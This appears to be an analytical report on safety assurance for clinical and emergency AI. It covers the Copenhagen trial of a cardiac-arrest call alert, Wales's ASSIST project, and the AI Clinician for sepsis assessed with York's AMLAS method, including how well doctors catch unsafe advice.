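The trial also showed that a vehicle can depend on work done outside the bus company. Vegetation growing into the road impeded the minibus in automated mode until somebody cut it back, whereas human drivers tend to brush past it. Flower and colleagues ask whether the bus's operational design domain assumes a certain standard of roadside maintenance, which would make the people who cut the hedges part of the work system.

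### The gaps side by side

The table includes the York review for comparison. A review may be absent from a row because its participants did not discuss the problem, so its absence does not mean they thought the problem was solved.

| Gap | Reviews that name it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator role | Preston and colleagues; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Farrell and colleagues; *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*; Flower and colleagues | Bus operators had mixed views of what the system could do |
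| Work system | Preston and colleagues; in part Flower and colleagues | An automated bus needed somebody to cut the hedges |
| Transfer from simulation to the field | Farrell and colleagues | A debris-catching robot met limits that the simulation had not shown |
| Data | Farrell and colleagues; Responsible AI UK; *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* | Medical data over-represent people in the US |
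| Explainability | Abeywickrama and colleagues; Farrell and colleagues; Responsible AI UK; *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* | A model's explanation may not show why it acted |
| Change after deployment | Farrell and colleagues; Responsible AI UK; Topcu and colleagues | Systems go into use without a plan for continued evaluation |
| Responsibility | Preston and colleagues; Abeywickrama and colleagues; Farrell and colleagues; Responsible AI UK | Several companies supply parts of one system |

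### How independent the reviews are

Counting the names in each row would overstate the agreement, because the British reviews overlap in several ways.

- **People.** Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester co-wrote the report on the regulators' workshop and took part in the Lorentz workshop. Colin Paterson of York, a co-author of AMLAS, attended the Lorentz workshop and the one in London, where John McDermid of York was also a participant. About a third of the people listed in the Lorentz report work at Manchester or York.
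- **Projects.** The nuclear inspection robot and the fire-fighting drone appear in both the Manchester and the Lorentz reports. Another Lorentz case, the mine-inspection drone project ASUMI, is one of York's demonstrators. DAISY, which Habli helped to develop, appears in both the Lorentz report and the Responsible AI UK paper.
- **Funders.** The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, supported the York review, the Manchester centre and Responsible AI UK. The York review's grant came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, whose lessons Responsible AI UK reviewed.

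The shared funder is the least worrying of these, since the council funds a lot of British engineering research. Shared projects matter more. If two workshops both conclude that the safety of the same nuclear robot is hard to demonstrate, they have largely found one problem twice. The researchers also read each other's work. On legal responsibility, for example, Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis of assurance gaps by Simon Burton, Habli, McDermid and others.

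The regulators' workshop is more independent than its list of authors suggests, because the six bodies drew on their own experience of judging safety cases. But the organisers asked them what challenges they foresaw, so the workshop was bound to produce a list of challenges. That list cannot show how common each challenge is or how much harm it causes.

The Australian review comes from outside this network and draws on trials, although the governments that contributed to the review also funded many of those trials. Flower and colleagues work at the University of the West of England, a member of the MultiCAV consortium, so they had a reason to present the trial favourably. Their finding about the operators' mixed understanding is more credible because it was not favourable to the project.

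The evidence for a gap around the operator's role is therefore fairly strong, because regulators, researchers and bus operators each provide a different kind. The main evidence that teams rarely study the wider work system is still the York review. The 11 Lorentz cases offer some support, but one is a York demonstrator and York researchers helped to develop another.

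## An AI alert for cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen and Wales

A randomised trial can measure how much the operator's role matters, while a review can only identify it as a gap. Copenhagen's ambulance service ran such a trial on an AI alert for emergency calls. The ASSIST team in Wales then studied an ambulance control room to prepare for the same product.

When someone's heart stops, a bystander has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within minutes. The dispatcher who takes the emergency call can explain how, but first has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. This is difficult partly because some patients still gasp, which the caller may mistake for breathing. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, estimate that call-takers miss around a quarter of arrests. Each minute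 of delay before an electric shock lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

### How the alert works

The software, from the Danish company Corti, uses one model to turn speech on the call into text and a classifier to predict from that text whether the patient is in cardiac arrest, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). It updates its estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a preset threshold, a warning appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

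According to Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) in *To explain or not to explain?*, after an alert the dispatcher should ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, then decide whether to treat the call as an arrest. The software can help a patient only by changing what the dispatcher does. It does not suggest questions or show which words triggered the alert.

Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, cite an earlier Copenhagen study of 108,607 recorded calls in which the software detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 72.5%. In *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales*, Corti advertises the potential to reduce undetected arrests by more than 40%. That figure fits the Copenhagen study, where the share of missed arrests would fall from 27.5% to 15.9%, a 42% reduction.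 This calculation assumes that dispatchers act on every correct alert.

### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alert on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software suspected an arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the warning. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and later excluded 4,588, leaving 654 to analyse. Most of the excluded calls were false alerts, where the Danish cardiac arrest registry had no record of an arrest. In some of the others, somebody had started CPR before calling.

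| Outcome | Warning shown (318 calls) | Warning hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The P value for recognition was .15, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Dispatchers who saw warnings missed 22 arrests, compared with about 30 if they had missed them at the same rate as the other dispatchers. The warnings may therefore have helped dispatchers recognize about eight more arrests, or they may have made no difference.

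The timing suggests that the warning had little effect on what dispatchers did. On average they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the warning appeared. When the software hid the warning, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. Anyone who relied on this comparison in a safety case would have claimed a benefit for patients that the trial did not find.

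### Why most alerts were false

The software's specificity was 97.4%, meaning it correctly gave no alert on 97.4% of the calls that were not arrests. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls were arrests, or about one in 150, so the remaining 2.6% amounted to about 4,400 false alerts, roughly four times the number of arrests.

| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |
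| Alert | 944 (85.0%) | 4,366 (2.6%) | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |

Only 944 of the 5,310 alerts, or about 18%, were correct. The error rate on calls without a cardiac arrest was low, but there were so many of these calls that most alerts were false. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, because they wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4% of the calls without one.

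For half the alerts to be correct, the software would need a specificity of about 99.4% while still finding 85% of arrests. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but also miss some of the arrests the software is meant to find.

A test on selected recordings can hide this problem. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association and the software's vendor, Corti, describes an Italian pilot that used 3,265 recorded calls. Arrests made up 42% of them, and the software wrongly flagged 3.49% of the rest. With that share of arrests, more than nine in ten alerts would be correct. In Copenhagen, the same false-alarm rate would make fewer than one in six alerts correct, even if the software caught every arrest.

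### Whether false alarms led dispatchers to ignore true ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency to discount warnings after many have turned out to be false or unimportant. A dispatcher who has followed up five alerts and found one cardiac arrest may understandably take the sixth less seriously, but an 18% chance of arrest still justifies asking the caller another question.

Sending an ambulance uses more resources than asking a question. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had treated every alert as an arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

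The trial did not test for alert fatigue. The researchers did not compare thresholds or report whether dispatchers' responses weakened over the 16 months. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, plausibly suggest that dispatchers may have lacked trust in the software because of the false alerts and the missing explanations.

Some of the trial's figures complicate this idea. The software showed warnings on 2,581 of the randomised calls, about five a day across the whole centre, so an individual dispatcher probably did not see many. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to almost two-thirds of the calls with false alerts, including those where the warning was hidden, so many of these calls must have sounded serious to people as well.

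Dispatchers may also have had little use for the warning, because they were already close to recognising most of the arrests. Or they may not have known how to respond to it, since Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that they should have trained the dispatchers more. A stricter threshold could reduce alert fatigue, but if the problem was poor training, it would only make the software miss more arrests.

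### What the trial could not detect

Blomberg and colleagues planned for 712 calls, enough to detect a gain of ten percentage points in recognition. But dispatchers without warnings already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Their rate was high because the trial included only calls the software had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise than the arrests that neither the software nor the dispatcher noticed.

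The trial observed a gain of 2.6 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so a useful benefit remains possible. Researchers would need about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points.

The researchers also could not measure whether the software made dispatchers less careful on calls without an alert, because they did not randomise those calls. Dispatchers who come to rely on the software might take the absence of a warning as reassurance, which would be automation complacency. This could cause harm because the software missed 15% of arrests.

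Downtime adds to this worry because dispatchers could not tell whether the software was running. The server was too small, and the software failed to process about a quarter of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. The failures were spread evenly, so they should not have biased the comparison. In ordinary use, however, a missing warning could mean either that the software had not detected a cardiac arrest or that it had not processed the call.

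Dispatchers may also have learned from the warnings they saw and applied this to calls where the warning was hidden, which would make the two groups more alike. Survival was not among the trial's outcomes.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" real-time support and cite the 93.1% and 90.5% as evidence. The trial confirmed the software's accuracy on live calls, but the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance, so it does not validate the support the software gave dispatchers.

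### How ASSIST studied the Welsh control room

The Copenhagen results might not have carried over to Wales anyway. Much of Wales is rural, ambulances may have to travel far, and some callers speak Welsh. In 2022 Corti was still testing the software in British English, and Sujan and colleagues warned that there might be too few arrest calls in Welsh to train it. EENA and Corti report that the Danish version was trained on 7,211 hours of calls. The French and Italian versions, trained on fewer than 100 hours each, reduced missed arrests by much less.

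ASSIST began in December 2020, according to LifeStories Magazine (2022). The Health Research Authority's *ASSIST* summary lists the team's research questions, including how staff would work with the AI, what training they would need and how the organisation would decide whether it was safe. The team planned 15 to 20 interviews with call-takers, paramedics, managers, IT staff and others. Topics included who should make the decision when an alert appears and how the service should investigate an incident involving the AI.

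The published plan mentions only interviews, by telephone because of COVID-19, but Preston and colleagues also report observations. It is therefore unclear how much of the control room's work the researchers saw themselves.

The team organised its findings using the SEIPS model, whose first version Carayon and colleagues published in 2006. For an alert like Corti's, the model's six elements could lead to questions such as these.

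| SEIPS element | Question about the alert |
|---|---|
| People | Do call-takers know that most alerts will be false? |
| Tasks | Can they follow up a warning while calming a caller and taking an address? |
| Tools and technology | How do they find out that the server has failed? |
| Organisation | Does anyone tell them afterwards whether an alert was correct? |
| Physical environment | Does noise in the room make it harder to hear the caller? |
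| External environment | Does data-protection law let the service test the software on its own calls? |

The model is most useful for finding problems that involve several elements at once. For example, lowering the threshold is a technical change, but it gives call-takers more false alerts to check, which lengthens calls and could leave the next caller waiting unless managers add staff. A test of the software would show only that it detects more arrests.

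A "people map" for the Welsh alert, like the one the team drew, has to include Corti's engineers and the data-protection regulator as well as the people in the control room, because the project depended on them too.

### The problem of the recordings

Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls to adapt and test its software. The ambulance service already records its calls, but it could not simply hand them over. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) explains why.

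The first agreements with Corti assumed that the data would be anonymous, but the team then realised that it could not guarantee this, partly because a voice alone can identify someone. The team considered it neither feasible nor appropriate to ask callers for consent, which would have meant reminding them of a traumatic event. British hospitals and ambulance services can rely on a patient's implied consent when they share information for that patient's own care, but safety testing did not appear to count as such care.

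This was a problem for the service, because it needed the recordings to show that the software was safe for Welsh callers. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had faced a similar problem when it shared 1.6 million patient records with Google DeepMind to test a kidney app. The health department's senior data-protection adviser criticised the legal basis for sharing them. The trust replied that it could not have approved the app as clinically safe without testing it on real patient information.

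The Welsh team considered running the software on the ambulance service's own computers, so that the recordings would never leave the service. Corti, the developer, was unsure whether a separate copy would work outside its usual development platform. Rees and colleagues also worried that this could shift the burden of safety assurance from Corti to the ambulance service. Neither organisation had experience of this kind of structured safety assurance, so they relied on outside experts, who then needed access to data from both.

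The service also had to assess the risks to people's privacy, but its staff lacked the technical knowledge to do this without Corti. The two organisations needed a confidentiality agreement before they could discuss the technical details. The team consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, which acknowledged that the case did not fit existing guidelines easily but gave no further formal advice. Negotiations lasted more than 18 months, and together with the time spent learning the rules, they took up most of the two-year project.

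### Whether Wales completed the safety case

The team planned to build the safety case in three steps. It would analyse the hazards and draft a safety argument, turn the resulting requirements into specific ones for the software and its display, and then test the system. The tests would measure people's workload and how quickly they recognised an arrest and acted on it.

All of this testing was to be done in a simulation, which could not show how call-takers respond after a year in which four out of five alerts have been false. Even a completed case would have needed further evidence from live use.

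The case was probably never completed. The University of York's project page, *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, reports that the team finished its interviews and set safety requirements for the clinical system, but describes the safety argument only as "started". It lists no finished case among the project's papers and presentations, though the list is incomplete, since it omits the published study plan. The last step also required software adapted to Welsh calls, and the team spent most of the project trying to get the data for it.

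The service also does not appear to have deployed the software. The University of York's *More than research*, an undated case study, states that the platform "has not yet been deployed" in Wales and that existing data-sharing mechanisms are insufficient for practical deployment. Other accounts could give a different impression. Corti's announcement describes the NHS as "implementing" the AI. Preston and colleagues write that the team "adapted" the platform, but they changed York's project descriptions to the past tense, and the original states that the team "will adapt" it.

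York presents the absence of a deployment as part of the project's success, because the team learned what future projects would need. This is partly fair, but the service reached the end of the project without the evidence to decide whether the alert was safe. It had not studied the alert in use and found it unsafe.

### Alerts in use by 2026

In Seattle, by contrast, the fire department began using Corti's AI on all 911 medical calls in December 2023 without telling the public or reviewing it under the city's surveillance ordinance, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). The department used it for more than two years before the public found out, according to *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (EMS1, 2026).

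A 2019 memo had warned that the AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race. The department began using the software on live calls without addressing the warning, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have called for it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. The Welsh service wanted its own tests because of a concern similar to the one about accents.

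Other emergency services are interested in AI, though often for different tasks. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI of some kind. The 740 professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

The evidence on cardiac arrest alerts has grown more slowly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response. Puticiu and colleagues report only one randomised trial of a call alert, the Copenhagen trial. In Andalusia, a project listed by TrialX is developing AI support for telephone triage of cardiac arrest and three other kinds of emergency.

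In the Australian state of Victoria, Karen Smith's team has developed another alert for call-takers and is testing it in a randomised trial, according to the Heart Foundation. The state has more than 6,500 cardiac arrests a year, so the trial could be large enough to detect a benefit too small for the Copenhagen researchers to detect. Its results are not yet available.

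## AI advice on sepsis treatment in intensive care

Advice on treating sepsis is harder to check than a cardiac arrest alert, which can be compared afterwards with a patient registry. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it often lowers blood pressure so far that too little blood reaches them. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and despite decades of research, nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

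In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. They later used AMLAS to assess its safety in one of York's demonstrator projects, and then tested how doctors, who are supposed to check the software's advice, respond when that advice is dangerous.

### How the AI Clinician learned to recommend doses

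Reinforcement learning trains software with rewards. A chess program, for example, gets a reward when it wins and gradually learns which moves tend to lead to a win. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) say the AI Clinician demonstrates that the same technique can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive care data.

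The software learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, without experimenting on any patient (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The records came from a database that covers 2001 to 2012. They show each patient's condition over time, the doses the doctors gave, and whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission. During training, the software received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.

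The software used these records to estimate how good each of 25 dose combinations was for a patient in a given condition. The estimate adds any immediate reward to the value of the best choice at the next step, so a death three months later can count against a dose given on the first day. The software then recommends the combination with the highest value.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the system uses 48 items from the patient's electronic record and makes a new recommendation every four hours. They add that nobody can record the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, so the software might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. It might also rely on a strange blood result that a doctor might ignore as a sampling error. And because it considers only the patient's current condition,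 it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides York's method for machine-learned components into six stages that run alongside development. At each stage, the team gathers evidence and uses it to write an argument, and these arguments together form the component's safety case. The team may have to return to any earlier stage after a bad test result.

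The work begins with scoping, in which the team derives safety requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole system. One requirement for the AI Clinician might be that it never advises leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The team must also describe the system and its surroundings, because a component needs stricter requirements if nobody will check its output.

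In the safety requirements stage, the team makes that list precise enough to test. For example, the team might define "dangerously low" as an average pressure below 55 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The requirements must cover performance, such as how often the component is right, and robustness, or whether it still works when its inputs vary. The team must also produce evidence that these are the right requirements, usually from expert review or simulation.

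The data stage produces three separate data sets, for development, internal testing and verification. The team must specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, justify that specification, and show that the data meet it. Relevance is a problem for the AI Clinician because its records end in 2012, and Habli and colleagues note that doctors have been moving away from fluids towards vasopressors.

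Model learning produces the model, a log of the main design decisions and the reasons for them, and the results of the developers' own tests. Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers must then verify the model by testing it against every safety requirement on data the developers have not seen. They produce the test results and a log of how they kept the data separate.

In the last stage, deployment, the team predicts what errors the model will make, records them in a log, and designs the rest of the system to stay safe when they happen. It must also test the complete system in realistic scenarios and provide the results. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tries out a diagnostic system for six months while clinicians can override it.

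Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) say that it does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and they adapt it in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. For example, software that learns by trial and error in a simulator generates its own data, so they replace AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The AI Clinician falls somewhere between supervised learning and this kind of trial and error. It learned from fixed records, which a team can inspect, but those records don't contain the right doses.

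### Four hazards and a penalty

When the team applied AMLAS, Yan Jia of York identified the software's lack of fixed rules against recommending obviously dangerous doses as a potential hazard, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four clinical hazards, each with an unsafe choice they could look for in the records. They examined 984,269 decision points.

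| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Times patients were in this condition | Times clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure (below 55 mmHg) | No vasopressor, and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure (above 95 mmHg) | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
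| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The team then retrained the model with a new reward that subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of the four unsafe choices. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was large enough to change the recommendations.

| Who chose | Unsafe choices | Share of all decisions |
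|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Modified model | 18,929 | 1.92% |

(The clinicians' four counts in the first table add up to 1,000 more than this total, perhaps because one decision can match two scenarios.)

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the modified model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians. But the penalty reduced the original model's unsafe recommendations by only 6%.

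A fixed rule could have removed all of the unsafe recommendations. Each scenario consists of measurements and doses that the computer already has, so a few lines of ordinary software could check every recommendation and block or flag the unsafe ones. Festor and colleagues mention constraints that block an action, but they report results only for the penalty. Blocking would sometimes be wrong, since some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, but a warning would leave that decision to the doctor. The researchers describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is, so a later version could include such a rule.

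The comparison with clinicians also favours the model, because some of the "unsafe" human decisions were probably deliberate, made for reasons that played no part in the model's choices. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and the records probably still include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

Festor and colleagues also report the totals for the training data, whereas AMLAS requires verification on data the developers have not seen. The totals show that the penalty changed the recommendations, but they are weak evidence that the model would be safer in another hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they did not address data management or deployment, although the original 2018 paper described the data.

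It is even less certain whether the recommendations would save lives. The team estimated the value of each way of choosing doses at 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the modified model and about 0 for the clinicians. These estimates come from patients whom doctors treated. If doctors gave high doses to patients who were already likely to die for reasons the records do not show, the analysis could wrongly attribute the deaths to the doses. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still describes most of the evidence on AI for sepsis care as retrospective and "hypothesis-generating".

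### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The team treated its next experiment as part of the deployment stage. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated patients each. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI's advice, and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor assessed the patient and chose doses for the next hour, then saw the AI's advice and could change the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

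The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the experiment did not test the AI Clinician's own recommendations. Each doctor saw six patients. The advice was safe for four of them, always including the first, and was an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. This caveat may have made the doctors more careful than they would be with an approved product.

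The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and would have let about 13 go ahead. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a senior or second opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected it. No colleague gave an opinion in the experiment. The abstract compares the 92% with a 29% rejection rate for safe advice, but the 29% excludes requests for help, which doctors made after 36% of safe recommendations. The 83% is the better figure for a safety case.

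Doctors who refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose can still be influenced by its advice when they choose a dose themselves. Doctors changed their initial prescriptions in 46% of all trials. The vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The fluid dose changed less after unsafe advice than after safe advice, by 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80. The unsafe vasopressor advice was further from normal practice, so the larger change in vasopressor dose is unsurprising.

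Counting how often doctors accept or reject advice misses this effect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a finer measure. Experts score the possible treatments on a grid, and the researchers record whether each doctor chooses a plan the AI mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else.

### What explanations changed

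Developers often propose explanations as a way to help doctors spot bad advice. The screen in the simulation showed four kinds at once:

- how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- how the doses would change the patient's predicted risk of death
- which five facts about the patient had influenced the recommendation most
- which three past cases had influenced it most.

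In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors also looked slightly more at the explanations, but with so few doctors the researchers could not tell whether this was chance. The doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after seeing unsafe advice.

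Every doctor in the simulation saw all four explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations changed anyone's decision. The 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues compared AI advice with and without an explanation, using 86 intensive care doctors who prescribed for patients described on a computer. The advice shifted their fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one, and it shifted vasopressor doses by the same amount in both cases. Some doctors commented that the facts listed in the explanation made no physiological sense.

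That experiment did not use deliberately dangerous advice, so it does not show whether an explanation would help a doctor reject such advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations. An on-screen explanation is therefore weak evidence that doctors will recognise an error.

### Whether a doctor will catch the error

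The AI Clinician only advises, so its developers could answer most of these worries by saying that a doctor will catch its errors. A safety case that relies on this has to show that the doctor will notice an error and have the time to check, grounds to disagree and authority to act.

The simulation gives the best evidence on whether doctors notice unsafe advice, but the conditions were favourable because a third of the advice was unsafe and the doses were extreme. Suppose that 1.9% of recommendations were unsafe, the modified model's rate, and that doctors reacted as they did in the simulation. Of the 19 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, doctors would stop 16 and let three through. They would also stop about 280 safe ones. But doctors who see one unsafe recommendation in 50 may check less carefully than doctors who see one in three. A six-patient experiment has little chance of detecting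 this effect, known as automation complacency.

Doctors may also miss an error that they often make themselves. Clinicians in the training records left low blood pressure untreated in 54% of the cases where the team considered this unsafe. Many had good reasons, but a doctor who often waits in such cases is unlikely to be alarmed when the software recommends waiting, even for a patient who needs treatment. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the doctors' 17% miss rate is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many errors reach patients, because it assumes that the AI and the doctors make unrelated mistakes, when this AI learned from doctors.

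Results from other fields vary widely. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. In a radiology study, specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists, but it still misled some of the specialists. Intensive care doctors are also specialists, which may be one reason they did fairly well in the simulation.

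Doctors in the simulation worked without time pressure and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. In a unit with ten sepsis patients, a system that updates every four hours would produce 60 recommendations a day, and checking them at that rate would take more than five hours. Doctors would need less time for patients they already knew, but they would also have interruptions and other work.

Habli and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma: the AI adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, but doctors are no safeguard if they accept its advice blindly. A third option is to glance at each recommendation and stop only the ones that look badly wrong. This takes less time, and the simulation suggests that it would often work. But it protects patients mainly from extreme doses, which a fixed rule could catch more reliably and without the risk of fatigue.

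Doctors have few grounds to disagree with the AI's advice because they do not agree with each other on the right dose. In the simulation, doctors with the same information prescribed very different amounts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, describes the influence of treatment on an individual patient's outcome as "largely unknowable". A doctor can be sure that a maximum dose of fluid is wrong for a patient with severe fluid overload. But if the advised dose is moderately too high, the doctor may only suspect that it is wrong, and the patient's recovery or death will not show whether it was.

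An AI that makes better decisions than doctors must sometimes disagree with them. Doctors then face the problem Bainbridge described, of checking a computer that decides better than its operator. Patients lose the benefit of the system if doctors reject every surprising recommendation, but doctors who learn to accept such recommendations will also accept some that are wrong.

Doctors have the strongest grounds to challenge the software's advice when they have information it lacks, for example that the patient is visibly swollen with fluid. But they may not always want to challenge it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an October 2026 study, five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine sepsis decisions and more receptive for complex ones such as continuing fluids and choosing vasopressors. Five people are far too few to show that this is typical,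 but if it were, doctors would be most open to advice when they are least able to check it.

A doctor's standing matters because a doctor who disagrees with the AI may have to defend the decision to colleagues. Each doctor had two trials with unsafe recommendations, and in one of them the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Most doctors held firm, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate a reliable rate. Still, a junior doctor might find it harder to resist a consultant who trusts the system than a nurse they have just met.

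Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Asking is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it protects the patient only if a senior colleague is available. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only when they can get senior advice. A hospital that adopted this condition would need to show that its night rota makes senior advice available.

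A safety case can therefore count the doctor as a partial safeguard against extreme doses, provided the hospital has evidence about workload and senior cover. There is very little evidence that a doctor would catch moderate errors, and no agreed way to tell afterwards whether one had.

### Whether the project should have studied the ward

Preston and colleagues criticise this project for not considering the wider work system at several stages of AMLAS. They do not say which stages, or name a hazard that the team missed.

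A study of the ward could have examined how the software would affect the nurse's decisions. In the simulation paper, Festor and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors do not usually prescribe hourly doses. The doctors set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drugs to reach it. Software that recommends doses to the doctor could therefore take decisions away from the nurse, who is at the bedside and can react within minutes. During scoping, the team could have asked who would see the recommendation, whether the nurse could depart from it, and what should happen if the patient's blood pressure dropped an hour later. The four hazards in the 2022 study concern only the patient's measurements and the doses.

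One reply is that AMLAS was never meant for this. Hawkins and colleagues limit its scope to the learned component and warn against using it in isolation. The safety requirements for the whole system have to come from other work, and the component's safety case depends on the assumption that they are correct. York has a separate method, SACE, for the whole system.

This is a fair defence of AMLAS but a weaker one of the project. If the component's safety case relies on a study of the whole system, someone has to do that study, and the 2022 paper does not describe a safety case for a ward. The AMLAS guidance also includes a note that teams should consider human oversight and automation bias when they set the component's requirements. But notes only clarify the required steps, and the guidance gives no method for finding out how people behave, so a team could complete every required step and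 still know very little about the ward.

Preston and colleagues also do not mention the simulation, although the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes it and says two human factors experts helped design it. Few of the other demonstrator projects tested so directly whether people would catch a machine's mistakes. But the simulation does not replace a study on a real ward, because each doctor treated one patient at a time, with a scripted nurse and no other patients waiting.

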